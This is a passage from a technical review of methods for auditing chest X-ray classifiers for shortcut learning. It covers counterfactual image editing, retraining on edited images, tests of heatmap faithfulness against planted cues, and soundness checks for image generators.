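They found 745 of the images (93%) realistic. This figure may be too high, because the team counted an image as artificial only when the reader's optional notes described it that way. Cooke and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 preprint that they had not mixed in any real images, which could also have inflated the result. For the journal version, they ran a second round that included real radiographs, and readers found 487 of 504 edited images (97%) realistic. The main text doesn't give the corresponding figure for the real radiographs.

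The requested condition was visible in 89% to 99% of images meant to show an enlarged heart, oedema, pleural effusion, pneumonia, hernia or lung mass. The rate was lower for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the team dropped both from the classifier tests.

They tested four publicly available models. Two were DenseNet121 classifiers from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained only on NIH images and the other on four collections. The other two, Google's ElixrB and Ark+, were foundation models, which learn general features from very large collections and can serve many tasks. For each model, the team converted every score to a percentile rank among the model's scores for the whole collection and reported the median change in percentile after each edit.

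Adding one condition to an image changed every model's scores for all the others. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose most, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. Both foundation models tended to predict oedema whatever condition the edit added. The classifier trained only on NIH images showed less of this behaviour than the one trained on four collections, so more varied training data did not solve the problem. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use the presence of any disease as a shortcut for predicting the others.

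### How many of the raised scores were correct

RoentMod's own reader results weaken that conclusion. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show oedema, and in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show each of the other conditions. They also saw oedema in 46% of the images edited to show an enlarged heart. If the heart really is larger in an edited image, a classifier is right to raise its score for an enlarged heart. The team removed images with unintended findings only if those findings were outside the eight conditions in the study, so images with unrequested enlarged hearts stayed in the test.

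RoentGen may have learned to enlarge hearts from its training data. In the preprint's selection of adult images, 21% of those from MIMIC-CXR and 2.4% of those from the NIH had an enlarged heart. The journal version states that edits changed pixel brightness only in the correct region for each disease, which is hard to reconcile with so many enlarged hearts in the edited images.

Unrequested heart enlargement cannot easily explain every rise in the heart score, though, because the team reported medians. If 40% of the images edited to show a mass also had an enlarged heart, a perfect classifier would raise its heart score only for those. The score would stay the same for the other 60%, so the median change would be zero. Enlarged hearts can therefore fully explain a higher heart score after an oedema edit, but not so easily after a mass edit. Many other hearts may still have grown slightly,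 too little for a reader to record but enough for a classifier to detect.

The scores for hernia are better evidence of a shortcut, since neither oedema nor an enlarged heart suggests a hernia. The team also compared heatmaps from before and after the edits. When the NIH-trained classifier scored an unrelated disease, its heatmap highlighted the condition RoentMod had added instead of the area where the scored disease would appear. A stricter analysis could use only the edited images in which readers saw the requested condition and nothing else.

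Cooke and colleagues compared edited images with unprocessed originals, so redrawing may also have changed the scores. They already had a prompt for a healthy chest, "no acute cardiopulmonary process". Running the originals through RoentMod with that prompt would show how much the scores change when the tool adds no disease. They acknowledge that the edits may include changes too subtle for people reading the images to see.

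Percentiles can also make a small change look large. If a hernia score rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, the patient may move above most others in the collection, yet no doctor would act on either score. The results are good evidence that these models' scores partly reflect general sickness, but the results do not show how often this would lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### Finding the cue with other classifiers

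RoentMod can test only the conditions that a user chooses to add. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) starts from the classifier instead. It uses Latent Shift to alter an image so that the score from the classifier under audit, the base classifier, falls. It then runs the altered image through other classifiers that each recognise one attribute. If the score for an attribute also falls, the base classifier probably uses some of the same features as that attribute's classifier.

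They measure the overlap by the relative change:

relative change = [f₁(x′) − f₁(x₀)] / [f_b(x′) − f_b(x₀)]

Here f_b is the base classifier, f₁ is one of the others, x₀ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image, and x′ is the altered version. Suppose an edit lowers a pneumothorax score from 0.9 to 0.3, and a drain detector's score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The relative change is −0.3 / −0.6 = 0.5. A value near 0 means the edit did not affect the attribute, and a negative value means the attribute's score moved in the opposite direction from the base classifier's.

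Cohen and colleagues demonstrated the method mainly on photographs of faces, with 40 classifiers for attributes such as smiling and arched eyebrows. To test it, they planted a bias by adding two classifiers together:

biased score = smiling score + 0.3 × arched-eyebrows score

For the original smile classifier, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 on the example face. For the biased version, it was 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the altered image.

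The test detected the planted bias, but under very favourable conditions. It used a single face, and the same eyebrow classifier both created and detected the bias. Eyebrows contributed only 29% of the fall in the biased score, despite their relative change of 97%, because that score includes only 0.3 of the eyebrow score (0.3 × 0.97 = 0.29). Smiling contributed the other 71%. A relative change measures how strongly an attribute moved with the prediction, not how much the prediction depends on it.

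The results for groups of faces are more useful for an auditor. The researchers averaged the relative change over 400 images per attribute and compared it with the correlations in the training labels. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the labels, but the relative change between the classifiers for these attributes was low. Smiling and having a pointy nose were only weakly correlated, but the relative change was high. A correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test a cue, but it does not show that a classifier uses it. A classifier can also link features that were only weakly correlated in the data.

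Using the method on chest X-rays would require a reliable detector for each cue of interest, such as drains, pacemakers and projection view. If a detector had learned a shortcut, such as recognising drains by the collapsed lung beside them, the relative change would be high even for a classifier that relied only on the collapsed lung. Latent Shift would also have to be able to draw each cue, which is doubtful for thin tubes.

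### Retraining on edited images

Once an audit has found a shortcut, the same edited images can serve as training data. Training a classifier on many images that show a lung mass but no hernia should weaken the association it has learned between the two. Cooke and colleagues generated 10,000 images of healthy chests with RoentGen and edited each one 16 times, twice for each of the eight conditions. They trained a DenseNet121 on about 80% of these images together with real images from 20,000 NIH patients.

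An edited image may contain conditions that nobody requested, so the team labeled those conditions with their rates from the reader study instead of marking them absent. For example, if readers had seen an enlarged heart in 40% of images edited to show an effusion, the enlarged-heart label for such an image would be 0.4.

The table compares the AUC of TorchXRayVision's NIH-trained classifier with that of the new one.

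| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.756 → 0.809 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.682 → 0.760 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.813 → 0.881 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.521 → 0.541 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | 0.660 → 0.881 | Not recorded | 0.784 → 0.898 |
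| Mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.617 → 0.606 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

The NIH column covers new patients from the collection that supplied the real training images. MIMIC-CXR is not fully independent either, because it was used to train RoentGen. The fairest tests are CheXpert and PadChest, where the gains were mostly between 0.01 and 0.06, apart from a gain of 0.11 for hernia. The journal abstract repeats the preprint's range of 3% to 19% for gains in internal tests, but the journal's revised table shows gains of 4 to 14 percentage points on NIH images.

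Fewer shortcuts are only one possible reason for the gains. The preprint's selection of NIH images had 191 with a hernia and 268 with oedema, while RoentMod supplied roughly 16,000 training images for each. On the NIH images, the classifier improved most on these two findings, as it would with extra examples of rare diseases even if it kept all its shortcuts. In addition, the baseline was a public classifier that other developers had trained on a different split of the data. Training the same network in the same way without the edited images would separate the effect of the edits from that of the training recipe.

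The team then repeated its earlier test on the new classifier. Adding one disease now had much less effect on the scores for others, although a mass still raised the pneumonia score too much, as oedema did the heart score. But the new classifier tended to underpredict a second disease when one was already present. The prompts had requested only one condition per image, so the classifier had apparently learned that one disease makes another less likely. This could be a serious fault in a hospital, where a patient with heart failure may well have an enlarged heart, oedema and an effusion together. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several conditions to the same image or recalibrating the scores during training.

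RoentMod also generated both the training and test images, so a classifier could do well on the test by recognising traces RoentMod leaves and learning which labels usually go with them. That would not help it with real radiographs.

### Removing dependence on view

The RadCF team tried to avoid this circularity by using one version of the generator to make training images and another to test the result. They compared three remedies, each of which doubled the size of the training set. One duplicated images with rare combinations of view and effusion. Another added copies with ordinary alterations, such as cropping, rotation and changes in colour. The last added copies with the view switched. These are the results for the strongest planted link:

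| Training | Predictions changed by switching the view | AUC, real images | AUC, view-switched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Duplicated rare combinations | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary alterations | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| View-switched copies | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 |

Only the view-switched copies brought the share of changed predictions close to the 7.0% measured without a remedy when the link was weakest. Without a remedy, the share here was 59.3%, higher than the 47% in the team's earlier experiment, but it varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The drop from 59.3% to 11.5% with the view-switched copies is large even given that variation.

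The classifier barely improved on real images. Its AUC there was 0.712 with view-switched copies and 0.703 without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both scores were far below the 0.85 that the same remedy reached with the weakest planted link. The classifier had become less sensitive to view but not clearly better at finding effusions in real patients. Its training set had only 31 real front-to-back images with an effusion, and switching the view in other images may be a poor substitute for more of them. The two generators were also versions of the same design, so they may share flaws that a classifier could learn to ignore. Testing the classifier on real images with the planted link reversed would avoid relying on either generator.

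### Alternatives that need less advance knowledge

Switching the view helps only if someone already suspects that the classifier relies on it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes counterfactual knowledge distillation, which makes new training images from the classifier's own errors. A generator alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher, who may be a human expert, decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The classifier is then retrained, and the cycle repeats.

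Suppose a generator changes a classifier's diagnosis of an image of a healthy chest to "pneumothorax" by drawing in a chest drain and leaving the lung intact. A radiologist would reject the new diagnosis, and the image would become a training example of a drain without a pneumothorax. The radiologist would not need to suspect drains beforehand or know anything about machine learning.

To decide when to stop retraining, Bender and colleagues use the share of altered images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, because accuracy on held-out images is a poor guide if those images contain the same shortcut. They report better results than competing methods on five datasets, which included faces, tissue samples from several hospitals and microscope images of rat ovaries, but no chest X-rays. Human teachers are impractical when the method needs answers for thousands of images, so the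 researchers also used an "oracle", a classifier trained on data without the shortcut. But a hospital that had such data could train its own classifier on it directly.

*DARC* (2026) uses outlines of devices and markers instead of edited images. The researchers outlined 40,213 of these objects, including pacemakers, tubes, electrodes and surgical clips, in 10,000 NIH images and trained a network to find such objects in new images. Their classifier uses the outlines to adjust its internal description of the whole radiograph. Another part of the classifier uses only small patches around six anatomical landmarks, so that disease elsewhere in the chest affects the score less.

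The "counterfactual" in this method is a calculation that estimates what the classifier would predict if the other disease were absent. It assumes that the features of two diseases in the same image combine roughly as a weighted sum. The final score is

P(disease | image) + λ · P(disease | image, other disease removed)

where λ is zero or more. The first term is still the ordinary prediction, with any shortcut it contains, so the formula can dilute the influence of the other disease but does not subtract it.

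*DARC* reports an average AUC of 0.857 on the NIH images, and moderately distorting the outlines or moving the landmarks changed this little. But the NIH test images contain the same links between devices and diseases as the training images, so a classifier could still use those links and get a high AUC. A more direct test would be to add a drain to an image without a pneumothorax and measure the change in score.

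## Testing heatmaps and other explanations against altered images

The edits used to measure a classifier's dependence on a cue can also test an explanation of its predictions. Suppose a heatmap marks the edge of the lung as the reason for a pneumothorax diagnosis. If the heatmap is right, removing the collapsed lung should lower the score, and changing something the heatmap left unmarked should have little effect. A common alternative is to check whether the marked area overlaps the disease, which is easier but doesn't test whether the classifier relied on that area.

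### The procedure, with an invented example

An auditor can test a heatmap in five steps:

1. Before editing anything, write down which cues the heatmap marks as important and which it leaves unmarked.
2. Remove a marked cue from the image, leave everything else alone, and record the change in the logit.
3. Do the same with an unmarked cue that could plausibly matter, such as a drain or a laterality marker.
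4. Redraw the image without changing either cue, as a control.
5. Repeat this on many images and compare the changes.

In an invented example, a radiograph shows a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and a chest drain, and the classifier gives it a logit of +2. The heatmap is good when judged by location, because 70% of the pixels it marks most strongly lie inside the outline a radiologist drew around the pneumothorax, and it barely marks the drain, which lies outside.

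| Version of the image | Logit | Probability of pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +2.0 | 88% |
| Redrawn with both cues kept | +1.9 | 87% |
| Collapsed lung removed, drain kept | +1.6 | 83% |
| Drain removed, collapsed lung kept | −1.5 | 18% |

Compared with the redrawn image, removing the collapsed lung lowers the logit by 0.3 and removing the drain lowers it by 3.4. The heatmap marked the collapsed lung, where a radiologist would look, but the classifier's logit depended much more on the drain.

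The heatmap can be right even if the score changes little in step 2. A classifier may give a high score when it detects either the collapsed lung or the drain, so removing only one changes little. An auditor should therefore also remove both. If the score falls only then, the classifier can use either one.

### Why overlap with the disease is a poor test

Heatmap location is usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the heatmap and the expert's outline divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 0 when they do not overlap and 1 when they match exactly.

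Cohen and colleagues used it to compare Latent Shift, which alters an image through an autoencoder, with three kinds of heatmap. These were input gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel; guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network; and integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. For Latent Shift, they combined each series of altered images into a single map by taking the largest change at each pixel. The table gives the average IoU over 80 images per finding for a classifier trained on seven collections.

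| Finding | AUC | Input gradients | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Atelectasis | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

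No method was clearly best. Cohen and colleagues kept as many pixels from each map as the outline contained, so an IoU of 0.33 means about half the marked pixels were inside the outline, and 0.02 means about 4% were. The size of the outlined area also affects the score. If an outline covers 3% of the image, randomly chosen pixels get an IoU of about 0.015, close to the results for pneumothorax.

The classifier ranked pneumothorax images reasonably well, but none of the maps highlighted the pneumothorax. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the classifier used spurious features or another disease, or that the outlines were wrong. One radiologist in their reader study suspected that the classifier was using the chest tube, which fits the first explanation. The images were only 224 pixels wide, which may have been too coarse to show the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

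Overlap has the same flaw as the radiologists' ratings of gradient maps after adversarial training. If the classifier relies on the tube, an accurate map scores worse than one that wrongly marks the lung. A low score can also mean either that the map is inaccurate or that the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image, and Cohen and colleagues themselves question whether outlines are a valid way to evaluate heatmaps.

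Agreement with radiologists also doesn't show that an explanation in words is faithful to the classifier. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler, 2024) describes CoCoX, which changes a classifier's internal description of an image and lists the medical terms that best account for a new diagnosis. Sadashivaiah and colleagues compared these lists with the signs radiologists use. For an enlarged heart, the main sign was among the top five terms for 97% of images with one classifier, while for pleural effusion the top five contained 46% of the main signs on average. But if a classifier relied on pacemakers, a correct list would include "pacemaker" and agree less well with the radiologists. The paper leaves tests of faithfulness to future work.

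### Resetting the classifier's weights

Another check changes the classifier instead of the image. A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change if the network's weights are randomized. Cohen and colleagues randomized the weights in stages, starting with the layers closest to the output and working backwards. At each stage, they recomputed the map and measured its rank correlation with the original.

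The correlation fell fastest for Latent Shift. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even after the researchers reset much of the network, so its maps must depend mostly on features of the image, such as the edges of the ribs and heart. Such a map can look convincing on any radiograph, whatever the classifier has learned.

This is good evidence against guided backpropagation but only weak evidence for Latent Shift, because a program that drew a new random map each time would pass the test perfectly. The test can rule out maps that ignore the classifier, but a map that passes may still mark the wrong cue.

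### Planted tags, stripes and blur

When researchers plant a shortcut in training images, they have a known answer to check an explanation against. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images, such as the hands of children who had not reached puberty.

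To confirm that each network had learned the shortcut, they then added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They considered a network reliant on the cue if more than 85% of these images moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved whichever cue was added.

The table shows results for the tag on hand X-rays. The figures are structural similarities between maps, where 1 means identical and two random images score almost 0. SmoothGrad, the method in the second column, averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

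| Maps compared | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tag in the image, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tag in the image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant network against normal network, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

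The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but they also marked it when the network ignored it (second row), with scores only 0.09 to 0.21 lower. On the dog photographs, input gradients matched the ideal tag map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). An auditor who saw a bright tag on one of these maps would learn little about whether the network used the tag.

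The last row represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn this person. Their conclusion is convincing for guided backpropagation, whose maps were much the same for both networks. The other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so their maps differed between the networks. An auditor would still struggle to use this difference, because auditors rarely have a normal copy of the network to compare against, and a map of an image without the tag cannot point to the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) likewise found that explanations often contain information about a shortcut in a form that people cannot see.

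The blurred background was harder still. None of the heatmap methods detected it reliably, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the researchers did not warn participants about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the classifier that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation, which is not a clear rejection. When they did warn participants, the median fell to 2 with TCAV, a method that measures sensitivity to concepts the user names in advance, but stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad.

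People may not reject a model even when a heatmap marks the shortcut it uses. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a network trained on images of birds against the sky and dogs against bamboo. The heatmaps closely matched the planted backgrounds, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 on one measure, yet users did not convincingly reject the network.

### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

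*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) describes a similar test on classifiers that detect an enlarged heart. The researchers added a shortcut to CheXpert images, which was either a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area at the bottom. The shortcut appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images and in none of the negative ones. The test images had the same mix, so the AUC rose as more of the positive images contained the shortcut. It reached almost 1 at 100%, so an auditor who looked only at the AUC would have chosen the worst classifier.

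Sun and colleagues scored the explanations only on images whose diagnosis changed when they added or removed the cue, so they knew that the cue mattered for each of those images. They measured two things:

- The share of the cue's pixels that were among the top 10% of pixels in the explanation. A random map would score about 0.1.
- The similarity between the explanations with and without the cue, which should be low, since the diagnosis had changed.

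One study tested five explanation methods, including Latent Shift, on an ordinary classifier and compared them with Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation. Attri-Net first generates a map for each disease, showing what would have to change in the image, and then bases its diagnosis on those maps alone.

Attri-Net and SHAP did best. SHAP estimates each region's contribution by hiding regions in many combinations. SHAP was excellent at finding the small tag, which probably fitted inside a single region, but had trouble with the long bright lines. Only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way a person could recognise. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on a shortcut, which agrees with the weight-resetting test.

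These results suggest that an auditor should match the explanation to the shape of the suspected cue. However, in some of the tests where every positive training image had the cue, adding or removing it changed no diagnoses, so the researchers could not score the explanations where the shortcut should have been strongest. Attri-Net's success also doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a different classifier that a hospital already uses.

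In a later study of *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" only to images with an enlarged heart. The text appeared clearly in the classifier's overall explanation for an enlarged heart. It also appeared faintly in the one for oedema, probably because the two conditions often occur together and the shortcut had spread from one to the other.

### The black dot

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, added a simpler cue, a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels, at the centre of pneumonia X-rays. The dot covered about 0.1% of each image. They report that it appeared in 90% of sick patients' images, but by their published counts it appeared in 78% (5,413 of 6,939) of those images and 10% of healthy patients' images. At those rates, a classifier that used only the dot would have an AUC of 0.84.

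The team trained a CycleGAN with the classifier's output as part of its objective, much as GANterfactual does. To flip a diagnosis from pneumonia to healthy, the CycleGAN changed the dot and left the signs of pneumonia largely alone. When a healthy patient's image already had a dot, it made the dot bigger to flip the diagnosis to pneumonia. The altered images therefore showed that the classifier used the dot as a cue and associated a bigger dot with pneumonia.

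The heatmaps in this study also marked the dot, but Kumar and colleagues made them by subtracting each altered image from its original, so they are not independent evidence. The team did not run an ordinary saliency method on the same classifier, so the experiment does not show whether altered images reveal the dot more reliably than saliency heatmaps do.

A CycleGAN might have changed the dot only because the dot was more common in one collection. The team also trained a second classifier with Group-DRO, a method that focuses on whichever group of patients has the largest error, such as sick patients without a dot. A generator trained with this classifier mostly left the dot unchanged and altered the lungs instead, which makes that explanation less likely.

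To measure the difference, they trained a separate dot detector d and calculated

latching score = |d(x) − d(x′)|

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The average was 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the Group-DRO one. The usual quality measures barely distinguished them. Structural similarity to the original was 98.0% and 98.4%, and the average change in the prediction was 0.91 and 0.96. An altered image can score well on every standard measure while showing nothing except the shortcut.

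### Looking for groups of heatmaps

A shortcut appears only in images that contain the cue, so an auditor may have to look through many ordinary heatmaps before finding a suspicious one. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) speeds this up by computing a heatmap for every image and grouping similar maps for a person to inspect. In one demonstration, half the handwritten zeros in a training set were red and all the other digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros fell into two groups, one where the network responded to colour and one where it responded to shape.

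*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested this under harder conditions, with little data and very few images that departed from the usual pairing of cue and label. It mainly compares ways to correct shortcuts, but most of those methods require knowing which images contain the cue. This information was difficult to get from SpRAy when the features were complex or the groups very unequal in size. Both problems are likely with real chest X-rays.

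Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent correction method. It uses a teacher to judge altered images, so the groups don't have to be known in advance. Delzer and Bender also helped develop this method, so a comparison by another team would be more convincing. They also found that validation sets with few exceptions to the shortcut are unreliable for choosing between corrected classifiers.

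### DeCoDEx and the hidden shortcut

When a classifier relies on a dot, a counterfactual image that changes only the dot is a correct explanation but a poor picture of disease. Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, set out to produce the picture of disease. They guide a diffusion model with a combined error:

total error = λ₁ · classifier error + λ₂ · detector error + λ₃ · difference from the original

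The first term pushes the image towards the opposite diagnosis. The second uses a separate detector to keep the dot present or absent, as it was in the original, and the third keeps the rest of the image similar to the original. The λ values set the balance between the three terms.

The researchers planted the dot in CheXpert images, this time with pleural effusion as the disease. Adding the detector raised the share of diagnoses the edits changed from 90% to 100% and lowered the latching score from 0.74 to 0.06. The altered images now showed the effusion appearing or disappearing at the bottom of the lungs.

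The classifier's accuracy in the four groups of patients shows that it did not diagnose effusion from the fluid, though anyone who saw only those images would think it did.

| Classifier | Effusion, dot | Effusion, no dot | Healthy, dot | Healthy, no dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 2.2% | 8% | 100% |
| Retrained with unguided edits | 98.5% | 0% | 16.6% | 100% |
| Retrained with DeCoDEx edits | 90.6% | 12.1% | 53.1% | 98.0% |
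| Group-DRO, no edited images | 90% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 88.0% |

The ordinary classifier relied almost entirely on the dot to diagnose effusion. It missed nearly every effusion in images without a dot and diagnosed effusion in 92% of healthy patients whose images had a dot.

These figures also cast doubt on the edits. When DeCoDEx removes an effusion and keeps the dot, the result should look like a healthy patient with a dot, and the classifier labels only 8% of such patients healthy. When DeCoDEx adds an effusion without a dot, the classifier should detect it about 2% of the time. Yet the edits changed every diagnosis. They probably contained something besides realistic disease, such as faint adversarial noise, and Fathi and colleagues do mention small changes throughout the images.

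Retraining the classifier with 200 of the edited images added raised its accuracy on healthy patients with a dot from 8% to 53%, but it still missed most effusions without a dot. When real medical devices took the place of the dot, the same kind of retraining raised accuracy on the two rarer groups by only about one percentage point.

In an audit, the detector is most useful as a second step. The auditor can first edit images without it to see what the classifier relies on, then use it to block that cue and search again, which may reveal another shortcut that the first had hidden. Fathi and colleagues note that a detector may block only some of the shortcuts in an image. This is a drawback for their purpose, but it helps an auditor find the shortcuts that remain.

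### Explanations from vision-language models

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image in words, and it can also write out its reasoning. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports that full written reasoning made expert radiologists more confident and helped them finish reports faster. Their greater confidence doesn't show that the model used the evidence it described. An auditor could test that by editing the image to remove the finding the model cites, then asking the question again.

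Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used edited X-rays to test whether answers depended on the right part of the image. They asked six open models questions such as whether there was evidence of an enlarged heart, using 6,170 findings that experts had marked with boxes. An answer passed if it met three conditions:

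1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image editor, RadEdit, removed the finding from inside the box.
3. The answer stayed the same in two versions where RadEdit had edited everything outside the box.

Only about one in ten correct answers passed, whether the models answered directly or reasoned first. The highest share for any model on any collection was about a third. Gemma3-4B, a general model, answered 85% of the questions from one collection correctly, but only 3.5% of those correct answers passed. MedGemma-4B, which had medical training, answered 58% correctly, and 34% of those answers passed.

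This may be partly because all the questions were about findings that were present. A model that always answered "yes" would be right every time but would always fail the second condition. Models may also have failed when they did use relevant evidence, either because RadEdit left traces of the finding or because the evidence extended beyond the box, as it does when a radiologist compares the width of the heart with that of the chest. One in ten is therefore a low estimate of how often the models used relevant evidence.

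Xiong and colleagues then used the answers that passed to compare 11 existing explanation methods with their own, MedFocus. MedFocus finds 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the heart. It blacks out the box around each region or certain pairs of regions, measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls, and reports the box with the largest effect. The table gives the average IoU with the experts' boxes for direct answers.

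| Image collection | Best existing method | MedFocus |
|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| PadChest-GR | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| VinDR-CXR | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The best existing method on the first two collections marked nearly the whole image, so it found all the evidence without narrowing it down. MedFocus did better, but its advantage was largest on ImaGenome, the collection that supplied its list of regions, and very small on VinDR-CXR. Blacking out the region MedFocus chose lowered the probability of the answer far more than blacking out an equal area elsewhere, which is more direct evidence in its favour.

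The comparison also provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the three conditions remove most answers that depended on one. Among the remaining answers, a method can do well by always marking anatomy. MedFocus has no region for a drain or a laterality marker, and it reports the whole image when no anatomical region has much effect. It did this more often for correct answers that failed the conditions than for those that met them. About 16,000 correct answers to the direct questions failed the conditions, and an auditor looking for shortcuts would start with them.

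## Checking that the altered images can be trusted

An edited image is a fair test of a classifier or a heatmap only if the editing tool made the change the auditor wanted and nothing else. If a tool removes a chest drain and also blurs the lung, a lower pneumothorax score could come from either change. Five faults can mislead an auditor:

- The rebuilt image differs from the original before any edit.
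- The generator cannot draw or remove the cue.
- One edit changes several things.
- The generator exaggerates traits that nobody asked it to change.
- Several different edits would flip the same diagnosis, and the auditor sees only one.

### Differences before any edit

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, set out three checks that work without a true altered image for comparison. Let f(x, a, a′) be the image a tool makes from x when the user changes its attributes, such as view or effusion status, from a to a′. A sound tool should meet these conditions:

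- **Null edit:** f(x, a, a) = x. Requesting the attributes the image already has should change nothing.
- **Reversal:** f(f(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x. Undoing an edit should restore the original.
- **Success:** f(x, a, a′) should have the attributes a′.

Repeating the null edit several times makes small distortions build up, so they are easier to see.

An auditor should run the null edit on images from the hospital in question, because a tool can work well on one collection and badly on another. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* describes a generator trained on CheXpert images and then adapted to NIH images. With the encoder and decoder unchanged, null edits of NIH images differed from the originals by 0.092 on LPIPS, where 0 means identical, and the differences were large around the lungs. The figure for CheXpert images was 0.024. Adapting the encoder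 and decoder as well reduced the NIH figure to 0.015. Retraining all of the network between them did not help (0.106), because a decoder cannot restore detail that the encoder has discarded.

These distances do not measure how much the distortion affects the classifier, so the auditor still needs the classifier's scores for the null edits as a baseline. The baseline may differ between images with and without the cue. For example, an encoder that loses thin tubes would mostly affect images that contain them.

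Reversal is harder to interpret because even a good tool could fail it. If a tool removes a chest drain and then has to put one back, it may have no record of where the original drain lay. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) also points out that a tool that always returns the original image gets a perfect score for both null edits and reversal. Only the success check would show that such a tool doesn't work.

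### Cues the generator cannot draw or remove

Researchers usually check whether an edit succeeded with an evaluator, a separate network that recognises the attribute, and the result depends heavily on which evaluator they use. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* used RadCF to try to change the effusion status of NIH images. The paper's own evaluators detected the requested status in 65.9% of the edits. Six public evaluators, applied to one set of edited images, detected a change in 32.0% to 47.2%.

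The gap was also large for an older generator that the team had fine-tuned to satisfy a set of classifiers. Its success rate was 99.1% with the team's evaluators and 63% to 77% with the public ones. Some of its edits probably contained patterns that only particular networks classify as fluid. The public evaluators ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so success rates are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how often an edit really worked.

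Monteiro and colleagues warn that evaluators can learn shortcuts too. If an evaluator recognises effusion partly from the projection view, switching the view will appear to change the effusion. The RadCF team tried to prevent this by training a separate effusion evaluator for each view.

When the evaluator is weak, it is also hard to tell whether an edit failed or the evaluator failed to detect it. The evaluator's AUC for medical devices in the Brazilian images was 0.939 on front-to-back images but only 0.743 on back-to-front ones. An auditor should therefore test the evaluator on real images first, and ask a radiologist to check some of the edits.

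### Edits that change more than one thing

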